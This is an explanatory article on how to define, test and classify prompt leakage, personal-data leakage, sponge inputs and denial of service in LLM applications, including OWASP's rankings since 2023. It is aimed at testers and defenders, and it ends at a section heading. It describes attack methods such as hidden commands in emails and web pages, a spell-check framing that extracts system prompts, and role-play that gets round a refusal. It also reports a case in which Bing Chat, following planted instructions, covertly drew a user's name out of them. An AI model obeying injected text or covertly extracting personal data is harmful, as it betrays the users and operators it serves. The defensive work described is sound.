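# Prompt leakage, personal-data leakage, sponge attacks and denial of service in deployed language models: definitions, tests and taxonomies

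## The four failures and the systems they occur in

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, a small piece at a time. Most people use one through an application that a company has built around it, such as a customer-service assistant or a search box over internal documents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats such a system as including the model, the developer's prompts, the stores of documents and memories, the interfaces to outside tools, the monitoring, and the people who run it. A problem in any of these parts can lead to one of four failures: the application reveals its hidden instructions, it reveals somebody's personal data, a single input makes it compute for far too long, or its users lose access to the service and its owner's budget is used up.

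Security engineers traditionally sort harms into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Prompt leakage and personal-data leakage are losses of confidentiality. Excessive computation and lost service are losses of availability and also of money, which the scheme has no category for. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify attacks that run up the bill as attacks on availability, which is an awkward fit because a service can run normally while its bill grows.

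### What each failure is

Prompt leakage is the disclosure or reconstruction of the system prompt or other hidden instructions. The system prompt is the text that a developer places before the user's messages and normally does not show to the user. The harm depends on what the prompt contains. For example, a customer might get a shop's assistant to recite a rule that lets it refund up to €50 without asking for evidence. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes a worse case, in which an attacker extracts a tool's credentials from the prompt and uses them elsewhere. That entry comes from a risk list by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, which has since replaced the list with a new edition (OWASP, 2026).

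Personal-data leakage is the disclosure of information about an identifiable person to someone not entitled to it. For example, a customer asks about her parcel and the reply includes a stranger's home address. This is a leak because of who receives the address, since giving it to the stranger himself would be ordinary service. Leakage can be intentional or unintentional, and MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, part of a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, includes both in its definition of information exposure.

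A sponge input is built to make a single model call use far more time, energy or tokens than an ordinary input would. The name comes from Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*. They sent a 50-character text to Microsoft's Azure translation service and raised its response time from one millisecond to six seconds. The amplification factor is the resources a test input uses divided by those an ordinary input uses for the same task, which here is 6,000. That is an extreme result against one service several years ago. A factor of about 30 was common across the language models they attacked.

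Denial of service is the loss or degradation of a service for its legitimate users, from any cause. For example, a script might send a shop's assistant so many questions that customers wait minutes for an answer. In a related attack, denial of wallet, an attacker drives up the victim's usage bill while the service remains available.

### One request, step by step

A customer opens the shop's help window and asks where her order is and whether she can still return it. Before passing her message to the model, the application should check who she is, how long the message is and how many requests her account has sent in the last minute. Without a limit on requests, a script can send them faster than the servers can answer, and other customers lose the service.

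The application then assembles the model's input, starting with the system prompt and descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as an order lookup and a refund form. It fetches notes on earlier conversations from a memory store, searches the shop's documents for passages about returns, and appends the customer's message. The hidden context is everything in this input that the developer does not intend the customer to see. Software splits the input into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and the model receives them as a single sequence.

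Both kinds of leak can start here, because the system prompt and the customer's question now sit in the same sequence and the model can copy any part of it into the reply. Training may make the model less likely to do so, but nothing prevents it. With personal data, the mistake may happen before the model runs. If the document search returns another customer's complaint, or the memory store confuses two accounts, the wrong text is already in the input. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, a retrieval system can leak in this way even if the underlying model is safe. A retrieved document may also contain planted text that the model follows as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and it can cause these failures and many others.

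The way text is cut into tokens also affects how much computation it requires. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a rare 16-character English word takes four tokens. A single typo raises the count to seven, and a deliberately awkward string of the same length takes 16. A character limit therefore only loosely limits the model's work.

The model generates text by computing how likely each possible next token is, selecting one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. Generation ends when the model emits the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of its output, or reaches a limit set by the developer or provider. An input that keeps the model from ending its output acts as a sponge attack, and a high limit allows that output to become very long. The model can also produce personal data that was not in the input, because models retain some passages of their training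 text and can later reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

For this customer, the model first outputs a call to the order lookup. The application runs the lookup, appends the result to the sequence and calls the model again. If the lookup accepts any order number without checking whose order it is, it will put a stranger's address into the context. If the model keeps calling tools, one question can lead to dozens of model calls. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore list expensive tool loops among the threats to availability.

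The application may run the finished reply through a filter before returning it. Filters catch some leaks, but one that searches for the exact wording of the system prompt will miss a translation of it. The application may then log the conversation and perhaps save a summary in the memory store. A summary saved under the wrong account can appear weeks later in someone else's conversation.

Personal data can leak from the model's weights, the context, retrieval, memory, logs or tool results, and each source needs its own remedy. For example, removing memorised text from a model does not fix a document search that ignores access rights. A finding that the assistant leaked personal data is therefore of little use to the person who has to fix the leak unless the tester can also say where the data came from.

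### Why long output costs more than long input

A language model uses the hardware differently when it reads input and when it writes output. During reading, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel. During writing, called decode, it must run once for each new token, because each token depends on those before it. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) explain in *The Cost of Context* that a graphics processor spends most of the decode phase loading the model's weights and stored intermediate results from memory, and little of it doing arithmetic.

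They compared the energy used to read and write tokens in two small models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2 7B, on Nvidia A100 hardware. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, an output token took about 850 times as much energy as an input token when the input was 1,000 tokens long, and about 750 times as much when it was 112,000 tokens long. At the longer length, which is about that of a novel, reading the whole input uses roughly as much energy as writing 150 tokens, a longish paragraph. With a less optimised program, the ratio was only 150 to 230, mainly because the program wasted so much energy on reading.

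These ratios probably overstate the gap on a busy server. Ruf and Detyniecki ran one request at a time, whereas a commercial server decodes many together and loads the weights once per step for the whole batch. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to a single warehouse trip that fills many orders. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did use batches in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, and they also found that total energy rose in proportion to the length of the output. But when they held the output at 128 tokens, processing the input took longer than generating the output once the input passed about 2,000 tokens. This is partly because the work required for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the input's length. Tests should therefore include long inputs too, even though each input token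 uses little energy.

What makes long output attractive to an attacker is that somebody else produces it. To impose a long input, the attacker has to send one, and the application can measure it and refuse it before the model starts. A short message can set off a long output, and nobody knows the length until the model has stopped. (All of these measurements concern energy or time. What a provider charges per token is a commercial decision and need not follow the same ratio.)

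Some of the output may also be invisible. Reasoning models generate intermediate text to work through the problem before or between the parts of the answer, and the user sees either a summary of this reasoning trace or nothing. According to *Reasoning models*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, the programming interface does not return these tokens, but they take up room in the model's context window and the customer pays for them. In an example from *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, an answer on OpenAI's developer forum, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a visible answer of 300 come to about 3,300 billable output tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude 4 models, in which the customer receives a summary and pays for the full trace. A tester who judged cost by the length of the reply would miss 3,000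 of the 3,300 tokens in the forum's example, so the figure to record is the provider's usage count.

### Sponge inputs are a method, denial of service an outcome

Shumailov and colleagues presented sponge examples as a denial-of-service attack, but the two terms are not synonyms. "Sponge" describes an input, which a tester can identify with two measurements on an otherwise idle system, while "denial of service" describes the effect on users. The glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the prevention of authorised access to resources or the delay of time-critical operations, without specifying a cause. It adds that "time-critical" may mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service.

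Sponge attacks and denial of service can each occur without the other. A hundred thousand ordinary questions about parcels can take down a shop's AI assistant without any sponge inputs. A sponge that makes one call 40 times as expensive may not affect other customers if the servers have spare capacity, and the shop then finds out when the bill arrives. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* accordingly gives separate scenarios for a flood of repeated requests, specially crafted expensive queries and denial of wallet.

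A tester who has measured a large amplification factor has not shown that anyone would lose the service. That depends on how many such requests the application accepts, and Shumailov and colleagues assumed a target with no rate limiting. A load test with ordinary requests does not test how the application handles a sponge attack.

### Canaries

When an assistant prints what looks like a system prompt, it may have made the text up, just as language models can invent plausible addresses for people who don't exist. To distinguish leaks from inventions, testers use canaries, which are unique strings each planted in only one place. They put one random string in the system prompt, another in a retrievable document and a third in a fictitious customer's record. If the third string appears in a conversation under a different test account, the tester knows that the customer record leaked. Testers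 must keep the strings out of their test messages, or the model may just be repeating them.

The absence of a canary proves much less, because the model may paraphrase the text around the string and drop the string itself. OWASP also warns that attackers can work out many of the rules in a system prompt by watching how the application behaves, without seeing the exact wording. Canaries can also go into training data, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list canary tests among the defences for that stage. Somebody has to plant them before training, though, so a person testing a finished application built on another company's model is usually too late.

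### Weakness, attack, vulnerability and impact

People use "weakness", "vulnerability", "attack" and "impact" loosely in conversation, which makes test reports less clear. MITRE defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise one of those three properties. Impact is the effect that losing one of these properties has on the organisation, individuals and others. For privacy, NIST specifically includes the adverse effects that people could experience when a system processes their personal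 data.

If a developer writes a database password into the system prompt of a shop's assistant, the password's presence there is a weakness, even if no customer ever looks for it. Someone who sends the assistant 40 messages designed to extract the password has made 40 attacks, whether or not any of them works. If one of them can work, and the password opens the database, the shop has a vulnerability. The impact is the harm that results when a stranger reads the customers' addresses, which some customers may have had good reasons to keep private, and the shop has to pay for the clean-up. If the prompt had contained only advice on tone, the same 40 messages could have produced the same kind of leak with almost no impact.

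Usage varies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call the weakness itself a vulnerability, which blurs a distinction that testers need, because showing that a prompt contains a password takes different evidence from showing that the password can be extracted. Unlike MITRE's definition, theirs allows for a vulnerability to be "accidentally triggered". For example, a mix-up between two sessions can show one customer another's order history when both have only asked about a parcel. A tester who looks only for successful attacks may never find this problem.

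## How to tell these failures from prompt injection

Prompt injection means making a model treat attacker-controlled text as instructions. It is a cause, while leaks, runaway computation and lost service are consequences, so one incident can involve both. Suppose a stranger sends a shop an email containing a hidden command, and its AI assistant obeys by sending him the customer list. This is both a prompt injection and a leak of personal data. If a software fault had sent him the same list, it would have been only a leak.

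Writers often put causes and consequences in one list. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define injection by its mechanism but also say that it includes prompt leakage and data exfiltration. Elsewhere they list injection, prompt leakage and resource exhaustion side by side as attack mechanisms. They let these categories overlap on purpose because real attacks combine them. In their example, a poisoned document delivers an injection that causes prompt leakage and then calls a tool with too many privileges. Overlapping categories work for a survey, but a tester who must record a single attack type still has to choose one.

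### How the term acquired several meanings

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. He explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he meant the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in the same context.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) divided prompt injection into goal hijacking, where the attacker makes the model print text the attacker chose instead of performing its task, and prompt leaking, where the attacker makes it print the application's own instructions. They attacked 35 application prompts running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and their best attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time at hijacking and 23.6% at leaking. Directly demanding the instructions worked only 2.9% of the time, and the 23.6% rate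 came from presenting the demand as a spell-check.

Those models are long out of use, but the classification has lasted. It suited the experiment, since every leaking attack they measured also told the model to disregard its instructions. But it has no obvious place for a customer who simply asks to see the assistant's instructions and gets them. Later surveys also pair hijacking with leaking, but classify them differently. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes them as the attacker's objectives, which makes them consequences, while *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes them as types of injection.

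In Perez and Ribeiro's experiment, the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker can also be someone who never opens the application but plants text where the application will later retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection and classified the resulting threats by effect, including information gathering, fraud and loss of availability.

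One of their tests shows how an injection can lead to a leak. They hid instructions in a web page open beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. The instructions told it to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. They then played a user who typed nothing malicious and asked about the weather. The assistant asked about the user's plans and work, learned that the user was a journalist, obtained a name, and offered a link that contained the name in scrambled form.

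On availability, Greshake and colleagues observe that attackers previously slowed models down by optimising sponge examples, but can simply tell an instruction-following model to do time-consuming work in the background.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, defines prompt injection more exactly. It represents the model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data, such as retrieved documents, tool results and memories. An injection is direct if the attacker's text is in u and indirect if it is in d. In both cases, the attacker designs the text to make the model treat it as a high-authority instruction and produce a response that violates the rules in s or the original intent of u. The survey classifies the attacker's goal, such as a leaked prompt or stolen data, separately, which gives testers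 the distinction they need between a failure's cause and its consequence.

Willison uses "prompt injection" more narrowly than most. He requires an application to have joined a trusted prompt to untrusted text; otherwise, "it's not prompt injection" (quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). This definition excludes someone chatting with a bare model but apparently includes a customer who talks a shop's assistant into reciting its prompt, because the developer's text and the customer's share a context. But Willison also objects to applying the term to attackers who directly trick a model into doing something embarrassing, and reciting its prompt might count as that. *LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) uses the term broadly, treating both jailbreaking and leaks of sensitive data as possible results of prompt injection.

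### Jailbreaking

Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies, for example by giving instructions for making a weapon. Damianakis and Psounis define it by its goal and its target, the model's own safety training, but define injection by how it works. The two overlap, but each can occur without the other. Extracting a shop's confidential system prompt is injection without jailbreaking, because it breaks only the application's rules. If a model has no system prompt, persuading it to produce forbidden content is jailbreaking but not injection, since there are no application instructions to override.

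Many sources draw the line elsewhere. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), which reports on a prompt-hacking competition, defines jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting. That definition would cover almost any case in which a user extracts a system prompt. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2024) classifies jailbreaking as a privacy attack and illustrates it with a prompt that extracts email addresses and phone numbers. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the vendor Pillar Security, warns that some products promise protection from prompt injection without specifying whether they address jailbreaks, direct injection or indirect injection, which is a reason for buyers to ask to see the test cases.

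Willison worries that developers who equate jailbreaking with prompt injection will ignore injection. They regard a model reciting a napalm recipe as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, but the problem is their own if the model obeys a stranger's email and forwards their customers' addresses.

### Why models do not keep data and instructions apart

Parameterised queries reliably protect databases against SQL injection. The developer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that language models have no equivalent. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden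 text are both part of the text that the model continues.

Developers can train models to prioritize the real instructions, or mark which passages are data. David C thinks these measures make attacks harder, but he sees them as imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. He argues that this flaw, which can be fixed in ordinary programs, may never be fixed in language models.

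### Four questions for classifying a finding

A tester can separate the cause of a finding from its consequence by asking four questions:

1. Whose text caused the failure?
2. Did the model obey that text as an instruction, against the wishes of someone with more authority?
3. What did the victim lose?
4. Would the failure remain if injection were impossible?

The clause about authority is there because users are supposed to give instructions. An assistant that answers a customer's question is following her instruction, which is not an attack. Damianakis and Psounis report that several vendors' documents rank the developer's prompt above the user's message and give no authority to retrieved pages, tool results or uploaded files. Vendors differ on some details, so a tester should use the ranking for the model being tested.

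To answer the last question, the tester has to imagine a model that never gives text more authority than it should have. No such model exists, so in practice the tester can remove the suspect text, leave everything else unchanged and repeat the test several times. If the assistant still sends out the addresses when the email contains no hidden command, the command did not cause the leak.

Here are the answers for seven findings:

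| Finding | Whose text? | Obeyed against higher authority? | What was the loss? | Remains without injection? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question returns the system prompt | The user's | Depends on the prompt | Secrecy of the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Prompt leakage; injection disputed |
| Hidden text in an email makes an assistant send out customer addresses | The sender's | Yes | Confidentiality of personal data | No | Personal-data leakage through indirect injection |
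| A model recites a memorised phone number | Training text, prompted by the user | No | Confidentiality of personal data | Yes | Personal-data leakage |
| A user's puzzle runs a reasoning model to its limit | The user's | No | Time and money | Yes | Sponge input |
| A retrieved page carries such a puzzle | The page author's | Disputed | Time and money | Possibly | Sponge input; injection disputed |
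| A flood of ordinary requests slows the service | The senders' | No | Availability | Yes | Denial of service |
| A cache bug shows another user's chat | Nobody's | No | Confidentiality of personal data | Yes | Personal-data leakage |

The email is the clearest case of both prompt injection and personal-data leakage. The assistant obeyed a sender who had no authority over it, and it would not have leaked the addresses without the injection. Greshake and colleagues anticipated attacks on assistants that read email, access personal data and send messages. The EchoLeak exploit later showed that injection could take data from a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, without the victim clicking anything.

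A memorised phone number is harder to classify if the model first refuses to give it and the user gets round the refusal with a role-playing story. The user has then jailbroken the model, and has arguably also committed a prompt injection if the developer's prompt forbade giving out phone numbers. But the number was already in the model's weights, and another user might obtain it with an innocent question. The memorisation therefore belongs in the report whether the tester classifies the story as a jailbreak, an injection or both.

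When the model works on the user's puzzle, it does what the user asked. The developer would probably have preferred a question that took less compute, but never stated that preference, so the user has not overridden an instruction. If the system prompt did limit effort and the user persuaded the model to ignore that limit, that step could fairly be called injection.

### The disputed cases

Whether the plain question counts as injection depends partly on what the system prompt contains. If the prompt does not mention secrecy, the assistant breaks no rule by reciting it, and the leak is not injection. If the developer told the model to keep the prompt confidential, the user's request has overridden the developer's instruction, and Damianakis and Psounis would count this as injection. Perez and Ribeiro's definition involves a malicious user, which would exclude a curious customer but include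 a competitor who typed the same words. That definition is hard for testers to apply, because they usually know what the user typed but not why. The dispute has little practical effect here, because Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's advice to treat a prompt as configuration that users may recover, and to keep secrets out of it, holds under every definition.

The retrieved puzzle is harder to classify. If the page contains an instruction to solve the puzzle before answering the user, it is an indirect injection that requests heavy computation. But the page may contain only the puzzle, and the model may start solving it because it seems relevant. A tester cannot tell from the visible answer whether the model treated the puzzle as an instruction or merely reasoned too long about data, and a reasoning trace, if available, may not show this either. Even a model that never followed instructions in retrieved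 pages might use thousands of tokens deciding whether the puzzle was relevant.

A tester can at least run the page in two versions, with and without a command to solve the puzzle. If both use the same number of tokens, the command had no effect on token use, and the tester should report the finding as a sponge input in retrieved text and leave open whether it is also prompt injection. A filter that searches retrieved pages for commands would find none in the version without them, but a cap on tokens per request would limit the tokens used by either version.

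### Why the label changes the fix

If the cause is injection, it is safest to assume that some attack will get through. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. Blocking the wording of one hidden command is therefore a weak fix for the email assistant.

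The better fix is to limit what the assistant can do after it has read a stranger's text. Willison recommends Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an AI agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The email assistant has all three. David C passes on an even simpler suggestion, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open the customer list. Both rules make the assistant somewhat less useful, since a shop may want one that can read a complaint, look up the order and reply.

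None of this would help with the cache bug, which an engineer has to fix in the caching code. Limiting the assistant's tools would not remove a phone number from the model's weights, and a flood of ordinary requests requires rate limits and spare capacity.

Recording only the cause or only the consequence of a combined incident also leads to bad repairs. If the tester reports the email incident only as a leak, the shop may add a filter that removes addresses from outgoing messages, and the next hidden command can make the assistant issue a refund instead. If the tester reports it only as an injection, the shop may block that command and close the ticket, even though the assistant can still access the customer list when it handles any incoming email. The report should have separate fields for the cause and the consequence.

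## How OWASP has defined and ranked the four categories since 2023

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications offers ready-made labels for a tester's findings, but it ranks causes and consequences together. In the two latest editions prompt injection, a cause, comes first, and the disclosure of sensitive information, a consequence, comes second. The four failures fall under three entries, because OWASP has never given sponge inputs an entry of their own:

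| Failure | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt leakage | No entry | System Prompt Leakage, 7th | Hidden Context Exposure, 8th |
| Personal-data leakage | Sensitive Information Disclosure, 6th | Sensitive Information Disclosure, 2nd | Sensitive Information Disclosure, 2nd |
| Sponge inputs, denial of service, denial of wallet | Model Denial of Service | Unbounded Consumption, 10th | Unbounded Consumption, 6th |

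The 2025 edition came out in November 2024. The 2026 edition came out in early August. OWASP dates its download page 3 August, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives 4 August. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, noticed that the cover pictured on OWASP's page was also dated 4 August. When he checked again on 12 August, the document listed its publication date as still to be determined, and OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

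LLM06 meant Sensitive Information Disclosure in the 2023 edition, Excessive Agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs) in 2025, and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. A tester who starts from an outdated page will use the wrong codes, so a report should include the edition year with each code, as in "LLM06:2026".

### Sensitive Information Disclosure

OWASP's "Sensitive Information Disclosure" entry has kept its name since 2023. It rose from sixth to second in the 2025 edition, according to SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]*, and stayed there in 2026. The 2025 version includes personal information and financial details. Infosecurity Magazine gives the 2026 definition as the exposure of confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel.

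This entry covers much more than personal-data leakage. If a shop's assistant reveals next month's wholesale prices, the leak falls under the entry even though it concerns no individual. The entry's second place therefore doesn't mean practitioners ranked leaks of personal data second.

Some leaks of personal data can also fall under other entries. One is Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which covers the technology behind document search and AI memory. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the example of a system shared by several companies, where one may be able to infer what another's documents contain, even with authentication in place. Another is Improper Output Handling, which now includes chat windows that automatically fetch links in the model's reply, since this can send data to an outsider. Anyone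 counting personal-data leaks from old test reports would have to search all three entries.

In the typical case, according to Infosecurity Magazine, users accidentally enter sensitive data into a model, which later exposes it in other interactions. A tester who checked only for reappearing user input would miss a different kind of leak, such as an order lookup that returns a stranger's address.

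### From System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure

In 2023, a tester who got an assistant to recite its instructions would have had to report this under prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure. The 2025 edition added a separate entry, System Prompt Leakage, though OWASP holds that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, and that disclosing it "does not present the real risk". The risk comes from what the developer put in the prompt or relied on it to do.

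OWASP argues that a prompt's secrecy can't be guaranteed, since a model trained not to reveal it may do so anyway. It also argues that permission checks, such as who may see a customer's record, have to be auditable and give the same answer every time, which it doesn't think language models can do at present. It wants such checks in ordinary software outside the model.

One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. OWASP says that attackers who learn the limit can exceed it, but this is true only if the prompt alone enforces it. If the payment system rejects the transaction, the attacker has learned only a number that the bank probably publishes in its terms. OWASP also says that such internal rules should stay confidential, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the prompt isn't a secret. The sensible reading is that a rule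 that must stay confidential doesn't belong in the prompt.

That advice works for passwords, which a developer can move elsewhere. It doesn't help a company that has spent months perfecting its instructions and doesn't want a competitor to copy them, because the model won't work as intended without them. The 2025 entry doesn't discuss this kind of loss.

It also focuses on the system prompt, which is only one part of the hidden context. The 2026 edition replaces it with Hidden Context Exposure. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's account that quotes the document at length, the new entry also covers tool schemas (descriptions of each tool's function and parameters), retrieved policy text, and anything else in the context that the end user can't see.

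SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, another vendor's page, explains why exposing tools matters. An attacker who extracts the schemas learns the names and parameters of the tools to target, even without obtaining a password or bypassing a rule. SecureFlag counts context as exposed whether the model repeats it or an attacker infers or reconstructs it, and considers the exposure relevant to security when it materially increases what the attacker can do. By that test, learning that an assistant's refund tool accepts any amount is a significant finding, while an instruction to sound cheerful has little security relevance.

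The wider scope makes the label less informative. "LLM08:2026" might refer to advice on tone, a refund tool's parameters or an internal policy. Read literally, "any other material" would even include a stranger's complaint that the document search put in the context by mistake, and leaking that complaint is also a disclosure of sensitive information. Testers should therefore name the item that leaked.

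OWASP's position on secrecy has hardly changed. It tells developers to assume that people can discover hidden context and to treat nothing in it as secret. In SC Media's summary, hidden context shouldn't be the *sole* control for authorisation. That is slightly weaker than the 2025 wording and would allow an instruction in the prompt to back up a real check.

The new edition also addresses the mixing of causes and consequences. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram of three concentric rings. The outer ring contains the ways in, which are injection, the supply chain and poisoned data. The middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, including Hidden Context Exposure. The centre contains the impacts, which are disclosure of sensitive data, excessive consumption and misinformation. The placement of Hidden Context Exposure fits leaked tool schemas well but fits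 a leaked trade secret poorly, because the exposure of a secret is itself the harm.

### From Model Denial of Service to Unbounded Consumption

The 2023 list had separate entries for Model Denial of Service and Model Theft. The 2025 edition combined them as Unbounded Consumption, which OWASP defines as an application allowing users "to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", or runs of the model. The results can include denial of service, degraded service, financial loss and theft of the model. Sponge inputs fit under "resource-intensive queries", and OWASP cites the paper by Shumailov and colleagues.

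The entry is now named for a weakness, the absence of limits, rather than for an outcome. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* lists denial of wallet among the scenarios the expanded entry covers. A tester can now report an assistant that lets one account spend the month's budget in an afternoon, without showing that any customer lost the service.

Including theft makes less sense for testing. Three of the seven examples in the 2025 entry concern copying a model's behaviour or stealing its weights. Such attacks often need many queries, so limits help, but an attacker could collect outputs slowly for months without exceeding any limit or disturbing another user. The recommended defences are just as mixed. Watermarking the output may help a company trace a copied model, but it won't stop an assistant stuck in a loop. A report that an application "passed"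 Unbounded Consumption is therefore of little use unless it lists what the tester tried.

The entry is also vague about accidents. All six of its 2025 scenarios involve an attacker, but Eilon Cohen of the vendor Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget without one. A missing limit leads to the same bill whether an attacker or a bug started the loop.

In 2026 Unbounded Consumption rose four places, more than any other entry. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes the rise to practitioners giving more weight to exhausted resources and budgets. The definition still includes copying the model, but Invicti reports that the emphasis has moved from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where an attacker can cause very expensive computation at almost no cost. Reasoning models and chains of tools make a single request more expensive,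 so limiting the number of requests is no longer enough. OWASP now asks for token limits, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt a runaway agent.

Cost asymmetry is different from the amplification factor, as one of OWASP's examples, stolen credentials, shows. A thief who uses a shop's access key to ask ordinary questions has an amplification factor of 1, since each question costs what it normally would, but the shop pays for everything and the thief pays nothing. A tester who looked only for sponge inputs would miss this attack. The new emphasis on cost asymmetry suits denial of wallet better than denial of service, because an attacker who rents thousands of machines to flood a service may spend a good deal of money and still cut off its customers.

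The 2026 edition also limits its coverage by referring readers to a separate OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for models that can call tools and carry memory between sessions. That list was first published in December 2025. A shop's assistant that looks up orders, issues refunds and remembers past conversations arguably falls under both lists, so its tester needs both.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

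Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read these records and found 6,639 of them, or 86%, detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%. Help Net Security quotes the project leaders as saying they gave the vote more weight because they didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn it.

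Sensitive Information Disclosure had similar ranks in the vote and in the incident data. The gap was largest for misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top by incidents. It rose two places. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

The two weights don't fully explain that result. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry ranked second on both would have scored 2 and beaten it, and Sensitive Information Disclosure seems to have been roughly in that position. So OWASP probably combined something other than ranks, perhaps shares of the vote, or used its judgement at the end. Either way, small changes in rank mean little. Hidden Context Exposure fell one place while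 its scope grew, which is almost no evidence of whether leaked prompts have become less dangerous.

### What incident counts can show

OWASP calls the shortage of injection incidents a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). This is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims hadn't noticed the attacks or had kept quiet about them, or if the databases recorded incidents by their consequences. For example, when an email assistant obeys a hidden command and sends out the customer list, the public learns of a data leak but may never hear about the command.

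Invicti goes further than OWASP and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working. This is hard to reconcile with what Wilson told ReversingLabs, that attackers' techniques are advancing faster than models are learning to detect them. A public record of successful attacks can't settle the matter, though figures on attempted and blocked attacks would help.

The record is probably incomplete for the other failures too. A flaw in widely used chat software has a good chance of reaching a vulnerability database, but a shop that discovers a leaked prompt or an unexpectedly high bill has little reason to report it to one. The counts also don't include the number of applications in use, so nobody can use them to calculate the probability that a particular assistant will fail.

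They can show that a failure happens outside the laboratory, and a large gap between the vote and the record, as with misinformation, gives practitioners good reason to check their assumptions. But the ranking shouldn't decide what a tester looks at first. If a company has put a database password in its system prompt, Hidden Context Exposure is more urgent for that company than most of the seven entries ranked above it.

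## How other taxonomies classify them, and how the schemes compare

A tester who finds OWASP's labels too broad can use several other schemes, but they classify different things. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, and MITRE's ATLAS classifies them by what the attacker does. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies developers' mistakes, including those nobody has exploited yet. One finding can therefore have a correct label in each scheme, and the labels may have little in common. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label sets and report that, for prompt injection, the NIST, MITRE and OWASP schemes share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

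### NIST AI 100-2: what the attacker wants

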